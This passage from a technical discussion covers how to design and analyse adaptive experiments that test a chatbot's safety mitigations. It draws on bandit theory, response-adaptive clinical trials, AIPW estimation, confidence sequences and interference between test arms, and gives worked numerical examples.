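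Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi (2025), in *Beyond ATE*, studied the harder goal of estimating the effect separately for each kind of traffic. They showed that pure harm minimisation can then be dominated. In their example, a treatment has a large effect on half of the traffic and a barely detectable effect on the other half. A bandit algorithm soon identifies the worse arm in the first half and stops using it there, so its estimate of the effect in that half never becomes accurate. In the second half it keeps experimenting, and with one covariate the regret there grows like n^(2/3).

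The experimenter could add control traffic in the first half until that half causes about as much regret as the second. Total regret would still grow like n^(2/3), but the squared error in the first half would shrink like n^(−4/9). This design dominates the bandit algorithm under Li and colleagues' definition, which ignores constant factors.

A safety team should be careful with that conclusion. If 100 excess harms occur in the second half of the traffic, the improved design may cause another 100 in the first half. Twice as many people then come to harm, although the growth rate is the same. Li and colleagues also see a kind of fairness in such designs, because the designs spread regret across groups. They do this by raising harm in the groups that had little of it, without lowering it for anyone else. In return, those groups get better evidence about how the treatment affects them.

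An even split can also be dominated in this setting. If nearly all the excess harm arises in a tiny fraction of traffic, assigning less of that traffic to the control arm prevents most of the harm and hardly changes the error averaged over all traffic.

The company can't always tell which designs are dominated, even after the test. In the first example, the barely detectable effect might be zero. There would then be no regret in the second half whatever the split, and pure harm minimisation would not be dominated. Li and colleagues therefore built an algorithm that makes only trade-offs that are efficient in every case the data can't rule out. They proved that any of these trade-offs leads to a final policy whose later losses are as low as possible, again up to constant and logarithmic factors. If that carries over to a real test, a company can decide how much harm to accept during the test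 without much fear of deploying the wrong version afterwards.

### What clinical trials have learned

Medicine has debated the same question since the 1930s. The method is called response-adaptive randomisation, and it bases each patient's chance of getting a treatment on earlier patients' results. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* describes the trial that did most to discredit it. In the 1980s, researchers assigned critically ill babies to either conventional treatment or ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, using a rule that favoured whichever treatment had been succeeding. The only baby who got conventional treatment died, and all 11 who got ECMO survived.

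With one patient in the control arm, the trial provided almost no information about the death rate under conventional treatment. This extreme imbalance was one reason for a second trial, which used fixed randomisation. The first trial had protected its own participants, but partly by leaving the comparison to be made in later patients. The floor on control exposure applies to a body of evidence as much as to a single test, so control exposure avoided in one test may only be shifted to the next.

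*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* quotes one critic who advises researchers to "Just Say No", and others who consider the method a noble attempt whose problems outweigh its benefits. Another problem is that the rule can favour the worse treatment if its early results are better by chance. The paper simulated trials of 200 patients in which the treatments succeeded in 25% and 35% of cases.

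| Assignment rule | Expected successes | Chance that the worse treatment gets over 20 more patients |
|---|---|---|
| A fair coin for each patient | 60 | 7% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 14% |
| A rule aimed at the fewest failures for a given variance | 61 | 0.3% |
| Always the better treatment (impossible in practice) | 70 | 0% |

Thompson sampling, a popular bandit algorithm, assigns each treatment with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the better one. It achieved half the possible gain but was twice as likely as assignment by coin toss to favour the worse treatment heavily. In trials of 654 patients, the chance of heavily favouring the worse treatment fell to 4%, and expected successes were 220, compared with 196 under equal randomisation.

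Another problem is that patients' prospects can change during a trial. In one of the paper's simulations, the two treatments were equally good and success rates rose by 24 percentage points over the trial. A rule that strongly favoured the leading treatment found a false difference almost 25% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The rule designed to minimise failures found one just over 5% of the time.

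Defenders reply that most of the criticism concerns Thompson sampling and its relatives, and that gentler rules avoid most of these problems. The rule in the third row of the table targets the RSIHR allocation, which Rosenberger and colleagues derived in 2001. For the chatbot, this allocation is almost exactly even, which seems to conflict with the finding that, at fixed precision, excess harm keeps falling as the control share shrinks.

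The two results are based on different counts of harm. Rosenberger and colleagues count every failure in the trial, including those that happen despite the better treatment. At a standard error of 0.05 points, an even split of the chatbot's traffic leads to about 620 harms in all, and a 10% control share leads to about 1,320, because that test is four times as large. But most of the additional conversations would have taken place anyway, and the mitigation makes them safer, so excess harm is the better measure for live traffic. The total count makes more sense in a medical trial, where a larger sample means recruiting more sick people and waiting longer for a result. Baldi Antognini, Giovagnoli and Zagoraiou give adjustable weights to precision and the benefit to participants instead of choosing a single goal.

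The record in practice is better than the ECMO trial suggests, though it is hard to interpret. *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* (Wilson, Julious and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 trials that planned to use the method. Of these, 88% began with a period of fixed allocation and 51% limited how far the allocation could shift. Among trials with results, none gave too many patients to an ineffective treatment, and the average trial was 22% smaller than planned.

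The 22% saving is weak evidence for response-adaptive randomisation itself. Wilson and colleagues calculated it by comparing each trial's actual size with its planned maximum, but 85% of the trials had also planned other adaptations, so stopping early could account for much of it. More than half of the trials with results did not adequately report how the allocation had changed. *A burn-in(g) question* notes that the method remains uncommon in trials used to decide whether a treatment works.

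For two arms, *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials* suggests a fixed split or tightly restricted adaptation. For several treatments and a shared control, it suggests giving the control arm a fixed, relatively high share and adapting only among the treatments. This seems sensible for a company with several candidate mitigations, because moving traffic from a weak mitigation to a strong one reduces harm, and the control arm still provides data for every comparison with it.

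### The ethics of withholding a mitigation

After 20,000 evenly split conversations, the company would expect the arms to differ by almost seven standard errors, and it would have no serious doubt about which was safer. The main ethical argument for moving traffic is that continuing to assign half of its users to the other arm would mean knowingly giving them the worse version in order to learn more.

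Medical ethics has a similar principle called equipoise, which allows doctors to randomise patients only while there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Some critics of adaptive trials argue that unequal shares imply one treatment is preferred, so nobody should get the other. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* answers that equipoise can also mean honest disagreement among experts, who need not be evenly divided. That answer helps early in a safety test, but not after the 20,000 conversations, when the experts would agree.

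The argument against moving traffic is that a faster test protects later users. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* uses the term "patient horizon" for everyone whose treatment depends on the result, inside the trial or outside it. Many of these people are in the trial when the disease is a rare childhood cancer, but nearly all are outside it when the disease is common, so a reliable answer then matters most. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users resembles the common disease.

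The strength of this reply depends on which version everyone else gets during the test. Suppose a company has 10,000 conversations a day, puts 1,000 of them in the test and leaves the rest on the old version. It will deploy the mitigation once the standard error reaches 0.25 points, a third of the effect. With an even split, this takes about four days, with 15 excess harms inside the test and 270 outside it. With a 10% control share, it takes about 16 days, with 12 excess harms inside the test and 1,100 outside it. The smaller control share prevents three harms among participants, but the longer test leads to more than 800 additional harms among everyone else.

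If everyone outside the test already has the mitigation, the delay harms nobody and the smaller control share is better. The company could then randomise all its traffic, so that every mitigated conversation adds to the evidence.

Qin and Russo reach a related conclusion for tests with many arms. They count regret over the whole population, including people who get the chosen arm after the test ends. In a simulation with six arms and 100 million people, they modified Thompson sampling to give the leading arm less traffic. This made the tests much shorter and hardly changed total regret. They warn that their theory assumes a population large enough for the benefits of the right decision to outweigh the losses incurred in finding it.

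The argument from later users justifies an even split only while the decision is open. In the example, 15 excess harms are enough to show that the mitigation works. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 points takes 372, and the other 357 only make the estimate more precise. If the mitigation also causes more needless refusals, the company may still need to know fairly exactly how much harm it prevents before deciding whether to keep it. But the company should be able to say which decision the extra precision would change.

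An experiment can also cause harm that its outcome measure doesn't capture. Li and colleagues recall that in 2000 Amazon randomly varied the price of DVDs to see how customers would respond. When customers found out, they accused the company of discrimination, and it was slow to regain their trust. Users who learned that a chatbot had randomly withheld a known protection from them would have a more serious complaint.

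A company that keeps a control group after deployment should set its limit as a number of excess harms, because a percentage is a poor guide to either harm or precision. With ten million conversations a day and the chatbot's harm rates, even a 1% control group would cause 750 excess harms daily. The floor gives the best precision possible under any such limit. If the limit is 30 excess harms, the standard error cannot fall below about 0.16 points without covariates, however much traffic the company has. Lowering the limit to 10 raises that minimum to 0.27 points, which is barely precise enough to show that the mitigation works, and even 10 would be far too many for a harm as grave as suicide.

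## Reaching the bound and computing valid intervals

In a real test, the company has to estimate the outcome variances as data comes in and use them to work out the best split. How well it does this affects how close the estimate's precision comes to the bound. Adaptive assignment also changes how the company should compute its margin of error.

### A batched design, step by step

The two-wave design, as Armstrong describes it, sets the split once, after the pilot. Li and Simchi-Levi instead update it after each of several batches. For the chatbot, the procedure could look like this:

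1. Before the test, write down the outcome, the covariates, the smallest share that any arm may get and the rule for stopping.
2. Split a pilot of 20,000 conversations evenly.
3. Estimate each arm's outcome variance and calculate the best split, subject to any cap on control traffic.
4. Keep that split for the whole of the next batch. When the batch ends, estimate the variances again from all the data so far and set the next split.
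5. For every conversation, log the covariates, the arm, the outcome and the probability of assignment to each arm at that moment.
6. Estimate the effect with cross-fitted AIPW.

Li and Simchi-Levi use about ln n batches of growing size. For 100,000 conversations, that is about a dozen batches, each about 2.7 times as large as the one before, with nearly two thirds of the traffic in the last. A small number of updates suits a test that relies on human graders. The first few batches would be too small to contain any harm, so the list above starts with a large pilot instead.

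The logged probability must be the one the system actually used. Suppose the company plans a 67% control share, but the system sends conversations to the mitigated model whenever the old one is busy. The true control share might then be 60% at peak hours, and weights based on 67% would be wrong.

Cross-fitting avoids training the model that predicts harm on the outcomes it will help to evaluate. The company puts each conversation at random into one of two halves and predicts the outcomes in each half with a model trained on the other. In an adaptive test, it is safest to train only on earlier batches. Li and Simchi-Levi also use data from one half to set the assignment probabilities in the other.

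Zhang and van der Laan use a different estimator, targeted maximum likelihood, which adjusts the outcome predictions until the AIPW corrections average zero. In their simulations, its variance came close to that of the ideal design.

### How many harms a pilot needs

The theory behind these designs assumes a large pilot. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, studied pilots that stay small however large the main test grows. The split estimated from such a pilot varies from run to run. Compared with an even split, it can at most halve the variance of the effect estimate, but it can also increase that variance without limit.

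Cai and Rafi found that with normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, a split estimated from the pilot beats an even one only if one arm's standard deviation is at least 1.43 times the other's. With a strongly skewed distribution, the ratio has to be at least 2.22. They also found that in the first ten completed experiments in the American Economic Association's trial registry, the arms often had such similar variances that estimating the split with a small pilot would probably not have helped.

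Skewed outcomes make variance hard to estimate because they have high kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variance comes from rare extreme values. The kurtosis of a normal distribution is 3, while that of the chatbot's yes-or-no harms is about 98 in the control arm and 398 in the mitigated arm. The relative error in an arm's estimated variance is therefore roughly one divided by the square root of the number of harms in that arm, however many harmless conversations the pilot includes.

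An evenly split pilot of 2,000 conversations would contain, on average, 10 harms in the control arm and 2.5 in the mitigated arm. The estimated variances would typically be off by about 32% and 63%, respectively. In the 8% of such pilots with no harms in the mitigated arm, that arm's estimated variance would be zero. Cai and Rafi's version of the rule then returns to an even split instead of sending all later traffic to control.

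With that safeguard, the estimated split does reasonably well for the chatbot, but it does worse than an even split when the mitigation is weak. The table shows how much more traffic, on average, each split would need after the pilot than the true best split would. It assumes a 1% harm rate in the control arm and a pilot of 2,000.

| Harm prevented | Expected harms in the pilot (control, mitigated) | Extra traffic with an even split | Extra traffic with the estimated split |
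|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10 and 2.5 | 11% | 3% |
| 50% | 10 and 5 | 3% | 2% |
| 20% | 10 and 8 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| None | 10 and 10 | 0% | 1.5% |

If both of the chatbot's harm rates were ten times lower, 86% of pilots this size would have at least one arm with no harms, so the pilot would rarely change the split. Estimating a separate split for each kind of traffic has the same problem. Among the 98% of conversations that the risk classifier does not flag, the mitigated arm of a 2,000-conversation pilot would average about 0.5 harms, and in 61% of pilots that arm would have none.

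Cai and Rafi tested three ways to make the rule more cautious. One returns to an even split unless the variances clearly differ, and the other two pull every estimated split toward an even one. One of these two, which they call exponential regularisation, gave the best compromise in their simulations. A company can also run its pilot until it has seen enough harms, instead of stopping at a set number of conversations.

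### AIPW errors as a fair game

In an adaptive test, the AIPW estimate is still the average of one score per conversation, which combines the predicted effect m₁(X) − m₀(X) with the weighted prediction error. Call the score of conversation t Γ_t. Its weight now uses e_t(X), the assignment probability in force at that moment. The predictions and e_t depend only on earlier data, so they are fixed before conversation t begins. Now take the average of the score given the past and the covariates. The conversation goes to the mitigated arm with probability e_t(X), and the formula divides by the same number, so the weighted error for that arm averages μ₁(X) − m₁(X). Adding the prediction m₁(X) leaves μ₁(X), the true mean. The control terms leave −μ₀(X) in the same way, and therefore

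E[Γ_t | past] = E[μ₁(X) − μ₀(X)] = τ

The error Γ_t − τ has an expected value of zero whatever happened earlier in the test. Kato and colleagues use this property, which makes the errors a martingale difference sequence. Similarly, a gambler in a fair game can change the stakes after every round, but the expected winnings remain zero. The estimate is therefore unbiased under any adaptive rule that keeps the probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, even if the predictions are poor. The errors are also uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances.

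A confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side also requires the estimate to be approximately normal. With good predictions, the error for conversation t has a variance of about V(e_t), which is Hahn's formula evaluated at the split used for that conversation. The central limit theorem for martingales requires the average of these variances to converge to a value that is the same in every run.

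Kato and colleagues guarantee this by requiring the predictions and the assignment probabilities to converge, and the probabilities to stay above a fixed minimum. In *Semiparametric Efficient Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, Cook, Mishler and Ramdas (2023) prove the result under weaker conditions. They set the minimum probability at step t to 1/k_t and let it fall as k_t grows, provided that the errors in the predictions and the split shrink faster than k_t grows. The split must still converge to one that gives every arm a positive share. In their simulations, the minimum starts at one half and falls to one tenth after about 1,600 units.

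In practice, a company does not know how fast its errors shrink, as Cook and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot check the condition on k_t directly.

### Why the observed harm rates are biased

After adaptive assignment, the harm rates a company observes in the two arms can be biased even though each assignment was random, so simply comparing them can give a biased estimate of the mitigation's effect.

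Suppose each conversation has a 50% chance of harm in either of two arms. Each arm gets one conversation. A third conversation then goes to the arm with less harm so far with probability 90%, or to either arm with equal probability if they are tied. The table shows the expected harm rate in arm A after all three conversations, for each possible outcome of the first two.

| First conversation in A | First conversation in B | Chance that A gets the third | Expected harm rate in A at the end |
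|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 50% | 12.5% |
| Harmless | Harmful | 90% | 22.5% |
| Harmful | Harmless | 10% | 97.5% |
| Harmful | Harmful | 50% | 87.5% |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average is 55%, although the true rate is 50%. After a lucky start, arm A usually gets more data, which pulls its estimated rate up toward the true rate. After an unlucky start, it usually gets no more data, so its estimated rate stays too high. The same happens in arm B.

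Dividing the third outcome by its assignment probability removes the bias. If the third conversation goes to A, the company counts its outcome as Y/e, where Y is the outcome and e is the probability of assigning the conversation to A. Otherwise it counts zero. The average of that number and the first outcome has an expected value of exactly 50%. But if A gets the conversation when e is only 10% and harm occurs, that harm counts ten times.

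*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) simulates an experiment that splits the first half of a million units evenly between two identical arms, then gives 90% of the rest to the arm that looks better. An arm's plain average is biased. Inverse weighting removes the bias, but the weighted estimate is not normally distributed. Its variance is almost four times as large in runs where the arm falls behind as in runs where it leads, so the combined runs produce more extreme errors than a normal distribution would.

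The bias would be tiny for the chatbot because the rule so rarely favours the wrong arm. If the company split 1,000 conversations evenly and then sent 90% of another 9,000 to the arm with fewer harms, the control arm's observed harm rate would be too high by about 0.007 percentage points on average, compared with a standard error of 0.27 points.

The problem is more serious when the arms are nearly equal. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, proved that under common bandit algorithms, the difference between two observed averages has a normal limit if the arms differ, but not if they are the same. However large the test, the normal approximation is also poor for some small difference between the arms. A company that uses ordinary intervals is therefore most likely to go wrong when the mitigation does nothing, and it may conclude too often that the mitigation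 works.

### Reweighting the scores

Hadad and colleagues keep the AIPW scores but average them with unequal weights. For one arm, the estimate becomes

(Σ h_t·Γ_t) / (Σ h_t)

where Γ_t is now that arm's part of the score. The simplest choice of weight is h_t = √e_t, with e_t the arm's own assignment probability. The variance of a score is roughly σ²/e_t, so multiplying the score by √e_t gives every conversation the same variance. The total no longer depends on which arm happened to lead, and the estimate is approximately normal even if the split never settles.

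The weights can also make the estimate more precise. In the rollout that moves from 10% to 90% over two equally busy weeks, AIPW with equal weights has a V of 11.1 if the outcome variance is 1 in both arms. Square-root weights reduce V to 5, close to the 4 that pooling the weeks would give if harm rates stayed constant.

The method requires the probability of assigning an arm at step t to stay above a constant times t^−α, with α below 1. The arm's share of traffic can shrink toward zero, but it must do so more slowly than under the best regret-minimising bandit algorithms, which reduce the weaker arm's share roughly in proportion to 1/t.

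In simulations with three arms, Hadad and colleagues used a minimum assignment probability of t^−0.7/3. When the arms were easy to tell apart, the worst one got only about 50 of 100,000 units, and normal intervals still covered the true value about as often as they should. This result does not carry over to rare harms, because fifty of the chatbot's control conversations would contain half a harm on average, far too few for a normal approximation.

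The weights introduce a small bias that disappears in large tests, and the interval is valid only at a stopping time fixed in advance. The basic method also assumes that the split does not depend on covariates. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) provides an asymptotically normal estimator for tests where the split does depend on them, again provided that no arm's probability reaches zero.

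### Analysing each batch separately

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by analyzing each batch separately instead of pooling the raw data. The split is fixed within a batch, so the difference between the arms' averages behaves as it would in an ordinary experiment. The company divides each batch's difference by its standard error to get a z-score, then adds up the z-scores and divides by the square root of the number of batches. The result is approximately normal even if the arms are equal and the split differs from run to run.

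In a batch of n units, an arm's probability may be as small as n^−α, again with α below 1, so the arm still gets more units as batches grow. If the split depends on covariates, the theorem requires a fixed minimum probability. It also assumes equal outcome variances in both arms. For yes-or-no harms, the variances are equal when the mitigation does nothing, but for an interval around a real effect, the company should use each arm's own variance.

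The method still works when the baseline changes between batches, because it only compares conversations from the same batch. Zhang and colleagues found that other methods could produce too many false positives when the baseline changed, while theirs kept the intended error rate.

In return, the batchwise method loses some power when conditions are stable, because it weights every batch equally, however informative. With one batch split evenly and another of the same size split 90/10, the loss is equivalent to discarding about 6% of the traffic. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, reweighted AIPW was slightly more powerful, but it needed around 500 observations before its error rate could be trusted, while the batchwise method was reliable with fewer than 300.

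### Monitoring continuously and stopping early

A safety team will want to check the results every day and stop as soon as the answer is clear, but ordinary confidence intervals are not valid when used this way. If the team computes an interval after every conversation and stops when one excludes zero, it will almost certainly find an effect where none exists, given enough time.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and the probability that all of them contain the true effect is at least 95%. The team can therefore stop the test at any time or extend it past its planned end.

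Kato and colleagues constructed such sequences for the AIPW estimator, and Cook and colleagues found much narrower ones. One of their constructions imagines a gambler for each candidate value θ of the effect. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above θ, so that after each conversation the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ_t·(Γ_t − θ)

where λ_t is the stake. (Another gambler bets that the score will be below θ, and the method averages their wealth.) If θ is the true effect, the game is fair. A theorem by Jean Ville then gives at most a 5% chance that the average ever reaches 20 dollars. The sequence drops each value of θ once the wealth has reached 20, and the values that remain form the interval.

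Small assignment probabilities make these intervals wide. If the smallest probability is 1/k, a single score can be about as large as k, so the gambler must keep each stake below about 1/k to avoid going into debt. Cook and colleagues also give a faster version with an explicit formula. With their settings, its interval extends at least about 22/t on each side of the estimate after t conversations under an even split, and at least about 81/t if the control arm gets 10%. After 10,000 conversations with a 10% control share, that is at least 0.8 percentage points on each side, which is more than the chatbot's whole effect.

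Asymptotic confidence sequences are narrower but rely on a large-sample approximation. *Online Data Collection for Efficient Semiparametric Inference* (2024) also constructs them for adaptive data. In Cook and colleagues' formula, the company chooses in advance the sample size at which the interval should be narrowest. Even at that size, the margin is about 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96, so reaching the same margin takes about 2.4 times as much traffic.

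Stopping early can easily make up for this. Suppose the chatbot company uses an even split and tunes the sequence for 100,000 conversations. The interval would typically exclude zero after about 7,600 conversations, and stopping then would result in 29 excess harms instead of 375 over the full run. The company would know that the mitigation helps, but the interval would run from almost no reduction to about 1.5 percentage points.

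Cook and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated tests of 5,000 units each, with a yes-or-no outcome and an effect of ten percentage points. The asymptotic sequences were the narrowest and kept the total error rate at 5%, partly because monitoring began only after 50 units. For the chatbot, most tests would still have no harm after 50 conversations, so a safety team should start monitoring much later.

The methods differ in how small an arm's probability may become.

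| Method | Limit on an arm's probability | When the interval is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted AIPW (Kato and colleagues) | Must stay above a fixed minimum and converge | At a planned end |
| Reweighted AIPW (Hadad and colleagues) | May shrink like t^−α, with α below 1 | At a planned end |
| Batchwise differences (Zhang and colleagues) | May be as small as n^−α in a batch of n, with α below 1; fixed minimum if the split uses covariates | After a planned number of batches |
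| Exact confidence sequence (Cook and colleagues) | Any known positive minimum, but small ones make the interval wide | At any time |

Equally weighted AIPW is enough for a test that keeps a fixed share of traffic in each arm and settles on a split, provided the company can wait until the planned end. If the company expects to stop early, it should choose a confidence sequence before the test begins.

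### Regression adjustment and covariate balancing

Li and Simchi-Levi developed two batched designs that reach V*, the bound at the best split. The designs differ in how they handle chance differences between the arms' covariates.

The regression-adjustment design assigns conversations independently within a batch and corrects for imbalance afterwards, using cross-fitted AIPW. Suppose the errors in the predicted outcomes shrink like n^−α and the errors in the estimated variances like n^−β. Apart from logarithmic factors, the mean squared error then exceeds V*/n by an amount of order

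n^(−1−2α) or n^(−1−2β), whichever is larger

Any positive α and β are therefore enough to reach the bound in large tests. If the only covariate is a risk flag, both exponents are one half and the excess is of order 1/n². Li and Simchi-Levi also proved that no unbiased method can shrink the excess faster in general. For targets that are not averages, such as an effect on the median, the prediction error must shrink faster than n^−1/4.

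The covariate-balancing design prevents the imbalance instead. It divides the covariates into bins and assigns the conversations within each bin in small shuffled groups, which keeps the arms' shares close to their targets. The final estimate then needs no model of the outcomes. With d covariates and a batch of m conversations, the remaining imbalance relative to ordinary sampling error shrinks like m^(−1/(d+4)). Making the batch a thousand times larger cuts it to about a third with two covariates, but only to a little over half with eight.

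Li and Simchi-Levi tested both designs on simulated data with four arms whose outcomes had very different variances. Each of the 3,000 repetitions used 10,000 units and two, three or eight covariates, of which only the first two mattered much. Regression adjustment beat an equal split in every setting. With eight covariates, it reduced n times the mean squared error of the estimated difference between two arms from 38.8 to 32.7, compared with a bound of 29.9.

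Covariate balancing was less consistent. With eight covariates, it reached 35.1 on the same task, but its error in estimating the effect on the median was 28.9, compared with 25.0 for an equal split. When Li and Simchi-Levi formed the bins from only the two important covariates, that error fell to 23.6. A company that uses balancing should therefore balance only a few covariates that predict harm well, and adjust for the rest in the outcome model.

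Li and Simchi-Levi also applied the designs to data from HELPMed, a randomised study of AI medical assistants for the general public. In that study, 1,298 participants worked through medical scenarios in 2,400 interactions, 600 with each of four assistants. The outcome was whether the participant chose the right course of action. Li and Simchi-Levi simulated adaptive tests by resampling these records 5,000 times for each design and sample size, and measured the total error in comparing three assistants with the fourth.

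| Interactions | Equal split | Regression adjustment | Covariate balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 5.43 | 5.28 | 5.03 |
| 2,400 | 5.27 | 5.02 | 4.84 |
| 4,800 | 5.10 | 5.00 | 4.97 |

The errors here are n times the total squared error, and the bound is 4.5. With 4,800 interactions, neither adaptive design clearly beat the equal split when it used all six covariates. Choosing two covariates after each batch lowered both designs' errors to about 4.8, a clear improvement. In their best settings, the adaptive designs reduced the error by 5% to 8%, so a company could reach the same precision with 5% to 8% fewer interactions.

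With 1,200 interactions, balancing did slightly better than independent assignment with the ideal split, which scored 5.08. So part of the gain probably comes from more even groups and not from learning the split. A company could get that part by balancing covariates within a fixed split, without adapting to outcomes.

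## What the bound assumes about traffic, users and harm

Hahn's bound assumes n independent units from one population. It also assumes that each unit's outcome depends only on its own arm and that the company records that outcome correctly. Live traffic can violate every one of these assumptions. If units are not independent, the company has less data than it thinks. If outcomes are recorded incorrectly or the arms affect each other, the formula may still hold, but for a different quantity from the one the company wants. A larger test makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

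### Many conversations from one user

Suppose the 100,000 conversations in the chatbot test come from 5,000 users with 20 conversations each, and the company randomises users. Someone who seeks harmful content once will probably seek it again, so one user's outcomes are correlated. If each user has m conversations and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of an arm's harm rate is larger than for independent conversations by a factor of

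1 + (m − 1)ρ

With a correlation of 0.1 in both arms, the factor is 2.9. In the control arm, this correlation means that a user with one harmful conversation has an 11% chance of harm in any other conversation, instead of 1%. The test is then as informative as 34,500 independent conversations, and its standard error is 0.085 percentage points instead of 0.050. A company that ignored the correlation would report 95% intervals that contain the true effect only about 75% of the time.

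Heavy users increase the loss. If nine users in ten have 10 conversations and the rest have 110, the average is still 20, but m in the formula becomes the average weighted by conversations, Σm²/Σm = 65. The factor rises to 7.4, and the 100,000 conversations give only as much information as about 13,500 independent ones.

Hahn's bound survives if the company treats users as its units. To get a correct standard error, it can add up the AIPW errors Γ − τ̂ within each user before squaring them:

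standard error² = (1/n²) · Σ over users (Σ over the user's conversations (Γ − τ̂))²

Randomising individual conversations would avoid most of the loss, because each user's habits would then affect both arms. However, users who retry refused requests would move between arms. The proofs for adaptive assignment also treat every outcome as a new draw, which is not true when a user returns. To address this in an adaptive test, the company can fix each user's arm at the first visit and change the split only for new users.

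### When harm rates change during the test

Live traffic changes from week to week, which breaks Armstrong's assumption of a single population. If the split changes too, pooling the weeks can reverse the sign of the estimated effect, rather than only understate it as in the earlier rollout example. Suppose the chatbot gets 100,000 conversations a week. In the second week, a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's safety training, spreads online and harm rises ninefold in both arms. The mitigation prevents three quarters of harm in both weeks, and the company raises the share of conversations that receive it from 10% to 90%.

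| | Control arm | Mitigated arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 180 harms in 90,000 (0.20%) | 5 in 10,000 (0.05%) | −0.15 points |
| Week 2 | 180 in 10,000 (1.80%) | 405 in 90,000 (0.45%) | −1.35 points |
| Both weeks pooled | 360 in 100,000 (0.36%) | 410 in 100,000 (0.41%) | +0.05 points |

The pooled figures make a very effective mitigation look slightly harmful, because most of the mitigated conversations took place in the bad week. To repair the estimate, the company computes the difference within each period k and weights it by that period's share of traffic:

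estimate = Σ (n_k/n) · (mitigated rate in k − control rate in k)

This gives −0.75 points, the true average effect over the two weeks.

The repair does not recover the lost precision. Li and Simchi-Levi's result that only the average split matters assumes stable harm rates. When harm rates drift, the week acts as a covariate, and precision depends on the split within each week. The estimate above has a standard error of 0.069 points, but it would have been 0.035 if the company had split traffic evenly in both weeks.

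*Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* allows for drift that adds the same amount to every arm's average outcome. Its model would not fit this example, where the jailbreak multiplies harm and so changes the effect. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference*, let outcomes change in any way from round to round. They define the effect as an average over the rounds that took place and estimate it by inverse weighting. Random assignment alone makes this estimate unbiased, so the population need not be stable.

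Wang and colleagues also provide a confidence sequence for this average. Its width formula allows for squared outcomes as large as 1, so the interval is much wider than necessary when harms are rare. For the chatbot, it would be more than ten times too wide. Their model fixes the potential outcomes of each round in advance, which excludes attackers who react to earlier assignments.

If attackers adapt, no weighting of past data can show how well a mitigation will work later. Suppose harm stays at 1% in the control arm, but attackers gradually learn to get around the mitigation, and harm in the mitigated arm rises from 0.25% to 0.40%, 0.55% and 0.70% over four weeks. An evenly split test correctly estimates an average reduction of 0.525 percentage points, but by the last week the reduction is only 0.30 points and still shrinking. The company wants to know the effect next month, but the bound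 applies only to the precision of last month's average.

Using only the last week's data brings the estimate closer to the present but roughly doubles the standard error, from 0.027 to 0.058 points. If the company uses an adaptive rule and has cut the control arm to 5% of traffic because the mitigation did well early on, the standard error for the last week rises to 0.14 points, and the company can barely tell whether the mitigation still works. A company that expects attackers to adapt should therefore keep a minimum control share for as long as it needs current estimates.

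### When the arms affect each other

The formula also fails to measure the intended effect if the arm assigned to one conversation changes the outcome of another. In the chatbot test with an even split, the mitigation prevents 375 harms among 50,000 conversations. Suppose a third of the users it stops open a new account and try again. About 62 of them land in the control arm and succeed, which raises its harm rate from 1% to 1.12%. The test then shows a reduction of 0.87 percentage points, but launching the mitigation for everyone would reduce harm by 0.75 points, because users who tried again could no longer land in a control arm.

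With interference, a user's outcome can depend on everyone's assignment. Thirty users and two arms already allow over a billion combinations, too many to test. *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* reduces the number with an exposure mapping, a rule that summarises the assignments that matter to each user, such as whether at least half of the user's contacts have the mitigation. It also groups users into clusters whose members all get the same exposure. If M combinations remain, the paper proves that in the worst case

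estimation error × √regret

is at least of order √M. This extends Simchi-Levi and Wang's trade-off for a single unit. With two exposure levels and five clusters, M can be as large as 32. Compared with a test that has only two combinations, the same worst-case error then requires about 16 times the regret, ignoring constants. The paper's algorithm reaches this limit, up to logarithmic factors, by trying every combination in turn for a while and then running an ordinary bandit algorithm. Wang and colleagues prove the same lower bound for outcomes that change every round.

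How much the company must know about who influences whom depends on the exposure mapping. A mapping based on users' contacts requires knowing those contacts, but one based only on clusters requires knowing only each user's cluster. If users mostly share tricks within separate online communities, the company can randomise whole communities, but clustering again reduces precision. With 1,000 conversations per community and a correlation of only 0.01 within communities, the variance is 11 times as large, so 100,000 conversations give about as much precision as 9,100 independent ones. Even then, a jailbreak posted on a public forum reaches every community. The company could instead switch all users between versions from one week to the next, but changes in traffic would distort the comparison.

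Arms can also affect each other through training data. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe how this happens on Roblox, a gaming platform. A new recommendation model gets a small share of traffic, while the old model keeps shaping what creators make, what becomes popular and what data both models learn from. The company wants to know how the platform would differ if it ran entirely on the new model rather than entirely on the old one. The test instead compares the two models on a platform that still runs mostly on the old one. Zheng and Zhao call the gap between these two comparisons algorithm adaptation bias and argue that it usually favours the old model.

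Zheng and Zhao report that Roblox launched a new thumbnail format in two phases, and both times the test before launch showed no significant effect but the analysis afterwards showed a gain. They also report that changes to the ranking algorithm showed small gains before launch and larger ones afterwards. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they give no effect sizes or intervals, the tests before launch may have been too small, and other things may have changed after launch.

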